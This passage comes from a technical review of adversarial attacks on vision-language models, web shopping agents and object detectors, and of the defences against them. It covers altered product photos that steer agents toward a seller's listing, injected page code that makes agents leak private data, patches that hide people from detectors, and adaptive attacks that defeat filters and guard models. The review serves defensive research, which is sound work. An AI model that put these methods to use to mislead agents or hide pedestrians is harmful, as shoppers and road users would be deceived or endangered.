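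| Attack | Budget | Captions | Detection | Region recognition | Localisation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 16/255 | 93.5% | 24.1% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 21.3% |
| Detection only | 16/255 | 45.1% | 82.7% | 68.3% | 51.8% | 31.6% |
| Region recognition only | 16/255 | 52.3% | 54.8% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 42.0% |
| Localisation only | 16/255 | 24.4% | 25.7% | 27.7% | 73.6% | 15.3% |
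| CRAFT | 16/255 | 76.5% | 56.5% | 84.9% | 64.9% | 47.1% |
| CoEvoAttack | 16/255 | 63.0% | 56.9% | 74.2% | 67.3% | 44.1% |
| CoEvoAttack | 32/255 | 70.7% | 61.1% | 84.6% | 62.8% | 44.3% |

The attack on captions changed 93.5% of captions but only 24.1% of detections, even though the same model parameters produced both. Using one model for two tasks therefore does not guarantee that an attack on one task will also work on the other.

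The last column is better evidence of a common cause than the separate rates. If CRAFT's successes on the four tasks were independent, about 24% of photos would fool all four (0.765 × 0.565 × 0.849 × 0.649). In fact, 47.1% did, or about five in six of the photos that fooled detection. This could be because all four outputs depend on the same altered features, or because some photos are easier to attack on every task.

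CoEvoAttack is not clearly stronger than CRAFT. Lin and colleagues give CRAFT a rate of 35.5% on all four tasks, well below the 47.1% its inventors reported. Their figures for four other attacks match the 2025 ones to the last digit, so they probably reused results obtained with half their own budget. An appendix table lists 62.3% as CoEvoAttack's rate for all four tasks, but the main results list it as the rate for at least three.

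The localisation rates may also overstate the effect. With a budget of only 4/255, CoEvoAttack succeeded on localisation in 63.6% of photos, but on each of the other tasks in less than 3%. When the user asks for a dog and the photo shows only a cat, a small perturbation may be enough to make the model draw a box around the cat without making it label the cat as a dog.

"Detection" here means that Florence-2 itself lists the objects and their boxes. Neither study tested a stand-alone detector such as YOLO. Lin and colleagues also report rates on all four tasks for two other unified VLMs, 22.4% for OFA and 51.0% for UnifiedIO-2. They describe these as transfer tests of images computed on Florence-2. But the rate for UnifiedIO-2 is higher than for Florence-2, which would be unusual for transfer, so they may have attacked each model directly.

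### Shared image encoders

Separate models can also share an image encoder. Many VLM developers connect a public one, often from the CLIP family, to a language model. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) lists LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, OpenFlamingo and one version of BLIP-2 as using the same type of OpenAI encoder. If a perturbation changes the encoder's output, every model that uses that encoder receives the changed features, whatever its task.

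*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker needs full access only to the encoder. They compute an image on an open copy and can then use it against any system with the same encoder. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, images computed for a classification task also affected other tasks without further optimisation. For ordinary photos, the attacker's chosen object appeared in 29.9% of captions and 23.4% of answers to questions about objects. For infrared images, the rates were 41.1% and 47.3%.

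A shared encoder doesn't guarantee that exact commands will transfer. In the WebMirage tests, photos altered using LLaVA-1.5 mostly failed on OpenFlamingo, although the two models use the same type of encoder. OpenFlamingo passes the altered features to a different language model, which may turn them into different words.

A detector such as YOLO normally shares no encoder with a VLM. Its developers train its network to output bounding boxes, so an attacker has to rely on two separately trained networks reacting similarly to the same pixels. That should make a separate detector harder to mislead, but how much harder depends on the attacker's goal.

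### Separately trained detectors

In an early study, *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) computed adversarial images on ordinary classifiers and tested them on detectors and other systems. They found it fairly easy to degrade the output of those systems. The attack they had in mind was on websites that screen uploaded pictures with several different models, where an attacker has to get past every model.

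Their loss contains no label or task. It uses the features Fₖ from one middle layer of the classifier and reduces their spread:

minimise std( Fₖ(x + δ) ), with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here std is the standard deviation, and ε was 16 steps. The attack flattens the features inside the network, which is similar to turning down the contrast of a photo. For example, if a layer produces the features 1 and 5, and the "cat" score weights them by 0 and 1, the score is 5. Flattening the features to 3 and 3 lowers the score to 3. More generally, flattening lowers the outputs that the original features supported most strongly. The researchers expected the attack to work across networks because the early layers of different networks detect similar simple patterns.

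They tested the images on Google's commercial vision service, using 100 photos per task and treating Google's output on the clean photos as correct. Object detection mAP fell from 100 to 32.9, and image-label accuracy fell to 23%. On other sets of photos, the service correctly read only 4.1% of words and recognised 35% of explicit pictures. Google does not reveal how the service works, so the four functions may share a network.

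The same attack also left five open detectors with a mAP between 2.5 and 19.8 on a standard photo collection. The damage depended on the perturbation's pattern as well as its strength. With the same perturbation budget, YOLOv3 scored 19.8 under this attack, computed on one classifier, and 35.3 under PGD, computed on another.

These results suggest that an attack can affect separately trained detectors. But the attack only degrades the output, and the attacker does not choose the error. A seller needs an agent to pick a particular carpet, and an agent that can hardly recognise anything on the page is as likely to pick a rival's carpet.

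In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested patches instead of faint changes to the whole photo. They took ten patches that other researchers had computed on three older classifiers, added them to photos with and without random noise, and measured the mAP of five detectors.

| Detector | mAP on clean photos | Points lost with the patch | Further points lost with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
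| Faster R-CNN | 36.9 | 3.3 | 12.7 |
| YOLO-v8 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 17.5 |
| YOLO-v9 | 51.9 | 4.4 | 12.8 |
| YOLO-v10 | 38.2 | 3.0 | 15.9 |
| YOLO-v11 | 45.7 | 4.2 | 16.0 |

Some of the small drop with the patch alone may come from the patch covering part of an object, as any square pasted onto a photo could, rather than from transfer. The comparison doesn't include a plain square, which would separate the two effects.

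Adding noise to the patch did far more damage than the patch alone, but the researchers' table has no column for noise alone. The mAP of YOLO-v8 fell from 36.69 to 33.41 with the patch, and to 15.87 with the patch and noise together. The patch alone lowered the mAP by 3.28 points, and the further drop of 17.54 could come entirely from the noise. If noise alone reduced the mAP to 19, for example, the patch would lower it by about 3 points with or without noise, and combining the two would add nothing beyond their separate effects.

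The classifier results suggest that noise may also make a patch more effective. On ResNet-18, the attack success rate rose from 46.1% with the patch alone to 78.3% with one kind of noise added. This rate seems to count only cases where the classifier gave the answer the patch was meant to produce, since on ResNet-50 accuracy with the patch was 60.9% but the attack success rate was only 7.0%. Noise alone would rarely lead to that answer, so the noise probably helped the patch on classifiers. Detectors may behave similarly, but the mAP figures can't show whether they do.

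### One method, eleven models

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, provide the best evidence that the same method works on both kinds of system. They attacked six detectors and five small VLMs that can draw a box around a person on request. They computed a separate patch for each model and digitally pasted it onto the middle of the person, at half the width or height of the person's box, whichever was smaller. The printability and smoothness terms and the random rotations were the same for every model. Only the score that the patch had to lower differed:

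- For an ordinary detector, it was the highest confidence for "person".
- For a detector that accepts text queries, it was the similarity between a region and the word "person".
- For a VLM, it was the probability of the token that begins the box.

The researchers first covered the same area with a plain grey square and excluded photos where the square alone made the model miss the person. The next table gives failure rates on the remaining photos for seven of the eleven models. A model fails if it draws no box or its box overlaps too little with the person.

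| Model | Type | All failures | No box | Misplaced box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 78.3% | 72.8% | 5.5% |
| Grounding DINO Base | Detector with text queries | 54.9% | 29.9% | 25.0% |
| YOLO-World | Detector with text queries | 18.2% | 15.6% | 2.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 57.7% | 56.7% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 55.2% | 53.4% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 20.1% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
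| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 9.2% | 0.7% | 8.5% |

Across all eleven models, the failure rate ranged from 18.2% to 78.3% for detectors and from 9.2% to 57.7% for VLMs. The ranges overlap so much that which model is used matters more than whether it is a detector or a VLM. So replacing a detector with a VLM would not necessarily make a system safer.

How a model fails seems to depend on its output format. InternVL3 and PaliGemma begin each box with a special token, so a patch that makes this token unlikely removes the box. Qwen3-VL writes coordinates as ordinary text and always gave a position, but the position was sometimes wrong. Software that processes the output can detect a missing box, but a misplaced one looks like a normal result. For a web agent that writes click coordinates, the equivalent failure is a click in the wrong place.

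The wording of the instruction also affects whether the attack works. With the patch unchanged, MiniCPM's failure rate rose from 9.2% to 42.7% when the request began with "Identify" instead of "Locate" and had other slight changes in wording. An ordinary detector takes no such instruction, so an attacker who wants to fool both kinds of system has to allow for differences in wording that affect only the agent.

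However, Liang and colleagues don't test the same patch on different models. Eleven patches and eleven models make 121 combinations, and they report only the 11 in which a patch was tested on the model used to compute it. The appearance of the patches suggests that many of the other combinations would fail, since patches computed on detectors have fine, detailed patterns, while those computed on VLMs contain shapes that resemble text.

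### Detectors inside web agents

Some agents contain a detector, so an attack on one could directly affect the other. *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a screen parser that works from the screenshot alone.

1. A detector finds icons and buttons. The researchers trained it on 67,000 screenshots of web pages, using the pages' code to locate the buttons.
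2. A text reader finds the written words and draws boxes around them. The software merges the two sets of boxes and removes those that overlap by more than 90%.
3. A captioner describes what each icon is for, and every box receives a number.
4. The VLM receives the numbered screenshot and the descriptions, and chooses a number.

The VLM depends heavily on this parser. On a standard test of finding the right element on a screen, GPT-4V scored 16.2% by itself and 73.0% with OmniParser. An attacker could make the detector miss an icon, which may leave the VLM with no number for it (a hiding attack), or report a button that isn't there, which the VLM may then choose (an appearing attack). On a screen, the attacker doesn't have to account for ink or camera angles. The text reader offers some protection because it can still find a button with a word on it.

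Patches can fool detectors of this kind. OmniParser scored 68.7% when Grounding DINO replaced its own detector. Liang and colleagues used patches to make two versions of Grounding DINO miss people in 54.9% and 63.6% of photos, though finding people is a different task from finding buttons.

A seller's perturbation would also have to affect the detection of important buttons, which are usually outside the product photo. In the DPATCH experiment, a small square in the corner disrupted Faster R-CNN across the whole image, so a patch can affect distant boxes in some detectors. It is unknown whether a faint change to a thumbnail could do the same to a screen parser.

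None of the agent attacks described so far target the parser's detector. Aichberger and colleagues needed a perturbation that changed the VLM's output but not the parser's when both received the same pixels, and they found one. This is weak evidence that detectors resist such perturbations, because the researchers had placed the picture where the parser drew no boxes. They could have noticed if the parser detected a false button there, but not whether the perturbation could hide a real one.

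Other agents use a single VLM to find where to click. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, found that such models were highly sensitive to adversarial perturbations and to low resolution. OS-Atlas, one of the two models that Ran and Zhao attacked, outputs the corners of a box, and the software clicks the centre. Locating objects with boxes is also what a detector does, so the attack shows that a misplaced box can make an agent's click fail. But like the tests on Florence-2, the attack involves a VLM and no separate detector.

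Visible decoys might also mislead a parser's detector. The icons that Yang, Jin and colleagues pasted onto screenshots worked to some extent on all 19 models they tested, without being adjusted for individual models.

### From the screen to paper

A perturbation made for a web agent would also have to still work after being printed and filmed to mislead a detector on a street. Han, Wu and their colleagues used their altered pictures only on screens, as did Aichberger and colleagues. Lin and colleagues list printing, re-photographing, lighting and viewpoint among the conditions they did not fully evaluate.

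A faint perturbation would probably not survive in its original form, because a change of 16 steps is small compared with a printer's colour errors and the effects of uneven light. Kurakin and colleagues did fool a classifier with photographed prints of such images, so these perturbations can survive under favourable conditions. But the patches that hide people from detectors at a distance use vivid colours and large shapes, which a seller could hardly add to a product photo without shoppers noticing.

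Liang and colleagues used data that happen to include a small test in the other direction, from detectors to VLMs. In 41 of their test photos, people wear shirts with patches that other researchers had computed to fool older detectors. Before Liang and colleagues added their own patches, the five VLMs found between 95% and 100% of these people. The six detectors found all of them, so the shirts did not fool these newer detectors either. The test therefore does not show whether a patch that fools a current detector would also fool a VLM.

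## Tests of defences

Old adversarial shirts did not fool the newer detectors that Liang and colleagues tested, but patches computed for those detectors often did. A defence can likewise look strong if researchers test it only with attacks designed for an undefended model. In a fair test, the attacker knows how the defence works and includes it in the optimisation. If a shop blurs every photo, for example, the attacker can blur the altered photo at each step before computing the gradient.

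A fair test also measures accuracy on clean inputs, because a shopping agent that never clicks on anything has an attack success rate of zero but can't complete a purchase.

### Filters and random labels

Han and colleagues tested WebMirage against three kinds of image filter and three checks designed for other attacks on agents. The filters changed every product picture on the page, including the clean ones. Clean accuracy starts at 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that the agents had completed with clean pictures.

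| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| JPEG compression | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Slight blur | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Random noise, up to 8 steps | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Random noise, up to 16 steps | 45.7% | 58.5% |
| WebSentinel | 86.5% | 98.6% |
| Consistency Check | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| WebGuard | 91.9% | 100.0% |

Blur was the only filter that did not reduce accuracy, and it lowered attack success by about 9 points. The stronger noise halved attack success but made the agents fail 41.5% of the tasks on clean pages. An attacker who prepares for a filter could probably regain some of the lost success. WebMirage already averages over random page layouts, and it could also average over compression or blur, just as attacks with printed patches average over lighting and angle.

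An altered product photo need not trigger any of the three checks. WebSentinel searches the page's text for injected instructions, and the photo adds none. Consistency Check compares separate captions of the pictures with the agent's own reading of them, but both can still identify an altered photo of a carpet as a carpet. WebGuard estimates the risk of the agent's next action, but clicking on a product need not appear risky, since the user asked for it.

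Han and colleagues also tested a defence designed specifically against WebMirage. At every step, the software gives each element a new six-character code, such as D7F3C9, instead of a letter. There are about 16.8 million possible codes, so an attacker cannot prepare a photo for each one. On retail tasks, attack success fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, averaged over five models, but clean accuracy fell from 100% to 15.9%.

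Much of this drop comes from the models' difficulty in clicking on any listing, rather than from protection against the attack. To click on a listing, the agent has to write the listing's code correctly, and these models usually failed to do so. With MiniCPM-o, the agent made the right choice in 5.3% of clean tasks and the attacker's choice in 5.5% of attacked ones.

By a rough calculation, random codes would increase the number of correct choices only if about nine in ten pages contained an altered photo. If p is the share of pages with an altered photo, an agent without the defence chooses correctly in at most 100 − 93.8p of 100 tasks. With the defence, it chooses correctly in about 16, even if we assume that the attack does no further harm. The two figures are equal when p is about 0.9. A wrong purchase is worse than a failed one, but an agent that fails 84 tasks in 100 is of little use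 to a shopper.

Training a model to handle random codes might restore its accuracy. Han and colleagues leave open whether the codes would still protect against attacks, since a model that can copy any code for the shopper might also copy it for the attacker.

### Warnings, paraphrases and separate captions

Wu and colleagues tested four defences on their GPT-4o agent. Without a defence, attacks through the agent's open captioner achieved the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks. The first two defences were prompts. One told GPT-4o to trust the picture over the text when they disagreed and to ignore instructions from the page. The other told it to stop immediately if it noticed such a disagreement or such instructions. Neither prompt lowered the attack's success rate.

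In the third defence, GPT-4o paraphrased the untrusted text before the agent read it, to try to weaken any instructions it contained. The attack still succeeded in 27.5% of the 200 tasks, only seven fewer tasks than without the defence. Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so a false caption such as "a blue dirt bike parked in the grass" stays false.

The fourth defence almost stopped the attack. GPT-4o captioned each picture on the page separately, and its caption replaced the existing text if the two disagreed. The perturbation had been computed for the open captioner, so it rarely affected GPT-4o's captions. This defence needs many more calls to the model, because most of the pages had more than ten pictures.

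This result does not hold if the attacker adapts. The CLIP attack also made 38% of GPT-4o's own captions adversarial, and Wu and colleagues treat that share as the upper bound on attack success. The true rate may be well below that, since an agent does not act on every false caption, but separate captioning no longer looks like a near-complete defence. The same kind of check barely affected WebMirage, which does not depend on captions.

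### Training a web agent against an attacker

Filters and checks leave the model unchanged. In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it to respond correctly anyway. For an image model with parameters θ, the aim is to

minimise over θ the average, over training images x, of the largest loss L( θ, x + δ ) that an allowed perturbation δ can cause.

Finding the worst δ for every image is expensive, so training uses an approximation such as a few steps of PGD.

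Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, applied the idea to web agents with a method called DMAST. Their attacker inserts page code, such as a fake form that asks for a password, instead of altering pixels. This changes both the screenshot and the text list of page elements. In a preliminary test, the attack was more effective through the screenshot than through the text list, even though it was made of words and buttons. An agent leaked private data in 34.4% of runs when only the screenshot contained the attack, 24.1% when only the text list did, and 35.7% when both did.

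DMAST trains a 12-billion-parameter model in three stages.

1. The model learns from successful runs by a larger model, both as the agent and as the attacker.
2. The larger model completes tasks on clean pages, and the software then adds an attack to each page. A third model sees both versions and writes reasoning that leads to the original action without mentioning the attack. The agent learns to reason in this way on the attacked page.
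3. The model plays both roles against itself. The agent earns a reward only if it completes the task and leaks nothing. It loses a point if it fails safely, so refusing to act does not pay.

The next table gives results on 100 VisualWebArena tasks, which are harder than the pages used in training. The attacker was the larger model, with fixed parameters.

| Agent | Private data leaked | Task completed safely |
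|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Untrained, with security prompt | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| DMAST | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| DMAST, with security prompt | 7.2% | 8.2% |

DMAST roughly halved the leaks, while three other training methods left them at 31% to 35%. The agent trained with DMAST completed only four more tasks in 100, which could be chance. The prompt stopped more leaks than DMAST did, and Liu and colleagues attribute its low completion rate to the agent refusing to act. The difference in completion rates is also small, but the evidence is clearer on the simpler pages, where they ran more trials. When both agents were given the prompt on those pages, the untrained agent completed 15.3% of tasks and the DMAST agent 25.0%.

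A fixed attacker is a weak test of a defence like this. During self-play, an attacker from halfway through the training succeeded about three times as often as the original one, and later attackers specialised in getting past the trained agent. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) notes that attackers who optimised against two earlier trained defences, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, got past both. The paper's method also keeps changing the training tasks so that the agent always has new ones to learn from. Against attacks from Kimi-K3, a model not used in training, task completion rose from 23.0% to 30.7%.

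None of this shows that a trained agent would resist the carpet seller's altered photo. Liu and colleagues write that extending DMAST to other goals requires only a new reward, but their attacker writes page code and cannot compute an image perturbation. Training an agent against altered photos would also require running a gradient attack during training.

Separate guard models have the same gap, because an altered product photo contains no injected instruction for them to find. *WebAgentGuard* describes a model that runs beside the agent and looks for such instructions in the page code and the screenshot. *WARD* lists the usual weaknesses of these guards, including false alarms, delays at every step and attacks on the guard itself, and trains its own guard against an attacker that adapts.

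### Permissions and confirmation

Developers can also limit the damage a misled model can do. An agent without terminal access can't copy a login key, even if the AgentHijack image misleads it. A spending limit caps the cost of a wrong order, and a list of approved websites stops an agent from opening the attacker's page. These limits don't depend on recognising the attack, so a better perturbation doesn't weaken them.

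Permission limits can't stop an agent from buying the wrong carpet, because buying the right one requires the same permissions to open a listing, add the item to the cart and pay.

Asking the user to confirm risky actions has a similar weakness, because the action an attack causes can look normal. Most users would probably refuse if an agent booking a hotel asked to run a system command, but a request to pay for a carpet looks normal when the agent is shopping for one, and so does the altered photo beside it. WebMirage rarely made agents choose a listing unrelated to the request, so the user would usually see a plausible product. WebGuard, which checks for risk automatically, left attack success at 91.9%.

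A confirmation page could help more if it also showed the closest alternatives with their prices, because the user could then notice a better match. None of these studies measured how often users would notice one.

### Finding and erasing printed patches

Printed patches are much easier to spot than altered product photos, so many defences for detectors try to find the patch and erase it. Zheng and colleagues compared nine defences of this general kind on 11 detectors, using 94 types of patch. Without a defence, the average AP for people was 31%. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, each raised it to about 76%.

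The defences differed far more in speed than in accuracy. NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image, while PAD took about 30 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel more than 400 metres.

LGS and NAPGuard worked well against printed patches. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches. PAD did worse than many of the other defences because it often mistook people for patches and erased them, so the object detector missed them. It probably made this mistake because it looks for regions that differ in content from their surroundings, as a person standing in a street does.

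Defences that learn what patches look like can miss unfamiliar ones. SAC, which marks the patch pixel by pixel, reached an AP of 4% against one clothing pattern. It reached 71% after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on a wider range of patches that did not include this pattern. Another retrained defence rose only from 18% to 22% on the same pattern. In Kumar and Agarwal's tests, the best image features for recognising patches also depended on whether the patches had appeared in training.

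Zheng and colleagues' main results use patches designed for the detector alone. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let the attacker adapt to each defence. Both groups tested Faster R-CNN, but with different patches and photos, so the columns below are only roughly comparable.

| Defence | AP, patches made for the detector alone | AP, adaptive patch | AP, adaptive clothing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
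| None | 46.4% | 37.3% | 0.2% |
| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% | 2.2% |
| LGS | 80.6% | 24.1% | 3.9% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% | 2.3% |
| SAC | 65.8% | 57.1% | 0.3% |

NAPGuard and LGS, which did well on printed patches, lost most or all of their benefit. LGS did worse than no defence. An attacker can get past LGS by adding a smoothness term to the loss, so that the patch no longer has the sharp contrasts that LGS removes.

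Jedi's results hardly changed, which fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation that Jedi looks for areas with unusually dense, irregular detail, and that a patch without such detail is weaker. The two groups disagree about SAC, which adaptive attacks easily bypassed in Zheng and colleagues' tests. None of the four defences worked against clothing patterns that cover most of the body, because erasing the pattern would also erase the person from the image.

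PAD also withstood Zheng and colleagues' adaptive tests, because its large segmentation model makes useful gradients hard to compute. This is weaker evidence than Jedi's result, since an attacker may still succeed by searching another way or by using a simpler model that imitates PAD.

### Training a detector against patches

Li and colleagues propose PBCAT, a form of adversarial training for detectors. Training only on patches did not work well, and larger patches made the results worse, perhaps because they covered too much of the object for the detector to learn anything. PBCAT therefore combines two alterations to the training images.

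- **A strong local patch.** The software picks a random place on an object, divides a square there into 64 parts, and alters the half of them with the largest gradients. The place has to vary, or the detector could learn to work out the object's position from the patch. Half of the objects get no patch, which helps preserve accuracy on clean ones.
- **A faint change everywhere.** The software also alters the whole image by at most 4 steps per pixel value.

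The software computes both alterations from the gradients it already uses to train the detector, so training takes about as much computation as usual. The table gives the average precision (AP) of person detection under adaptive attacks. The patch uses the method of Thys and colleagues, and AdvTexture and AdvCaT are clothing patterns.

| Training of Faster R-CNN | Clean photos | Patch | Clean rendered scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
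|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint changes only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT lowered the detector's score on clean photos by less than one point, a much better trade-off than any of the filters achieved against WebMirage. The clothing patterns did not appear in training, so the protection also extends to some new attacks. The faint change provides much of that protection. When Li and colleagues left it out and trained with strong patches alone, the detector scored 35.4% against the patch attack and under 2% against the clothing.

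PBCAT helped other detectors less evenly. With it, FCOS scored 58.0% against the patch, compared with 53.9% after ordinary training, and DN-DETR scored only 16.8% against AdvTexture. A detector with an AP of 60% is far better than one with 0.2%, but a car that relied on it alone would still miss many pedestrians.

The numbers come from digital tests, which Li and colleagues argue are harder for a detector to pass than physical ones because printing and lighting weaken an attack. They also ran the detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothing and report that it found the people in most frames. The clothing's creators supplied the videos, so nobody had adapted the patterns to PBCAT.

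### Guarantees against one patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a given object. The proof holds even against adaptive attackers who know everything about the defence. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) describes the first such defence against hiding attacks on object detectors. For every certified object, the system either detects at least part of the object or raises an alert, whatever the patch looks like.

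DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where objects are. Each feature in the second network depends on only a small window of the image. If the patch is p pixels wide, the window r pixels wide and the windows s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most

⌈ (p + r − 1) / s ⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a 32-pixel patch and 33-pixel windows placed 8 pixels apart, that is 8 by 8 features out of 48 by 48, or under 3%. If the second network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

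To certify an object, the researchers model the worst case by setting every feature that the patch could affect to zero. They then check whether the remaining features still indicate an object. They repeat this for every allowed position of the patch and certify the object only if every check succeeds.

Few objects are certified. The next table gives the share certified against one 32 by 32 pixel patch, with YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector. A patch of that size covers about 0.6% of a 416 by 416 pixel image.

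| Photos | Patch far from object | Patch near object | Patch on object | Clean images with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (everyday scenes) | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| MS COCO (everyday scenes) | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| KITTI (driving) | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

A sheet held in front of the body belongs in the "on object" column, where the guarantee covers about one road user in 50. But an object without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable, because the attacker might have only a few places to put the patch. Many objects in these photos are also tiny, and in MS COCO more than 44% are smaller than the patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compared guarantees with real attacks on image classifiers. On complex photos, the guaranteed share for several defences was close to the share of attacks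 they stopped, but it was further below that share on simple pictures of traffic signs.

DetectorGuard lowers clean AP by less than one point, but its false alerts may be a bigger problem. At 30 frames per second, a rate of 1.7% averages one false alert every two seconds, though they would probably come in clusters. A car also needs a safe response to an alert, and if that response is to brake, an attacker could try to trigger it.

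*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) outputs a box around the object instead of an alert. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image, covers each side of a line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on the other side. Some of the covered areas will contain the whole of a single patch, wherever it is, and the detector may still recognise the object from the part still visible. This method certifies about two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard and reduces performance on clean images by about 1%. It does not need to know the patch's size or shape, but each line requires two more runs of the detector.

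Certified defences offer guarantees, but they don't give the best average results. In a test by Zheng and colleagues with one patch per scene, YOLOv3 reached an average precision of 69% with either certified defence and 87% with NutNet or NAPGuard. Certified defences are most useful against an attacker who studies the system, and least useful against several patches or a whole patterned outfit, which their proofs don't cover.

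### Which defences carry over

Adversarial training is the most promising defence for the two fields to share, because the faint changes used in PBCAT resemble those in an altered product photo. But a vision-language model is far larger than Faster R-CNN and has to read text and follow instructions as well as recognise objects, so its loss of accuracy may not be as small as it was with PBCAT.

Finding and erasing the altered area suits object detectors better than web agents. Finding the area is easy for a web agent, because its software can often tell from the page's code which pictures come from sellers. But erasing a product photo removes much of what the agent needs to choose a carpet, whereas a detector can still recognise a pedestrian from the legs after a defence has covered the patch on the chest.

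Random noise weakened WebMirage, but adding noise to images made patches more successful against the classifiers that Kumar and Agarwal tested. A filter that adds noise could therefore help on a shopping page but make a camera less safe.

Other defences depend on the system around the model. A shopping agent can usually wait a few seconds for extra captions or a user's approval, while a car has to react within a fraction of a second. But some cars store the signs they have already detected, which makes it harder for an attack to hide a sign, and a car can compare its camera data with data from other sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes this comparison as a defence, but warns that training a system against attacks on one sensor can make it more vulnerable through another.

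A cross-check works best when the attacker cannot influence the second source. A printed sheet that hides a pedestrian from a camera-based detector does not affect a radar signal. A web agent can compare a product's photo with its title and description, but the seller supplies all three.
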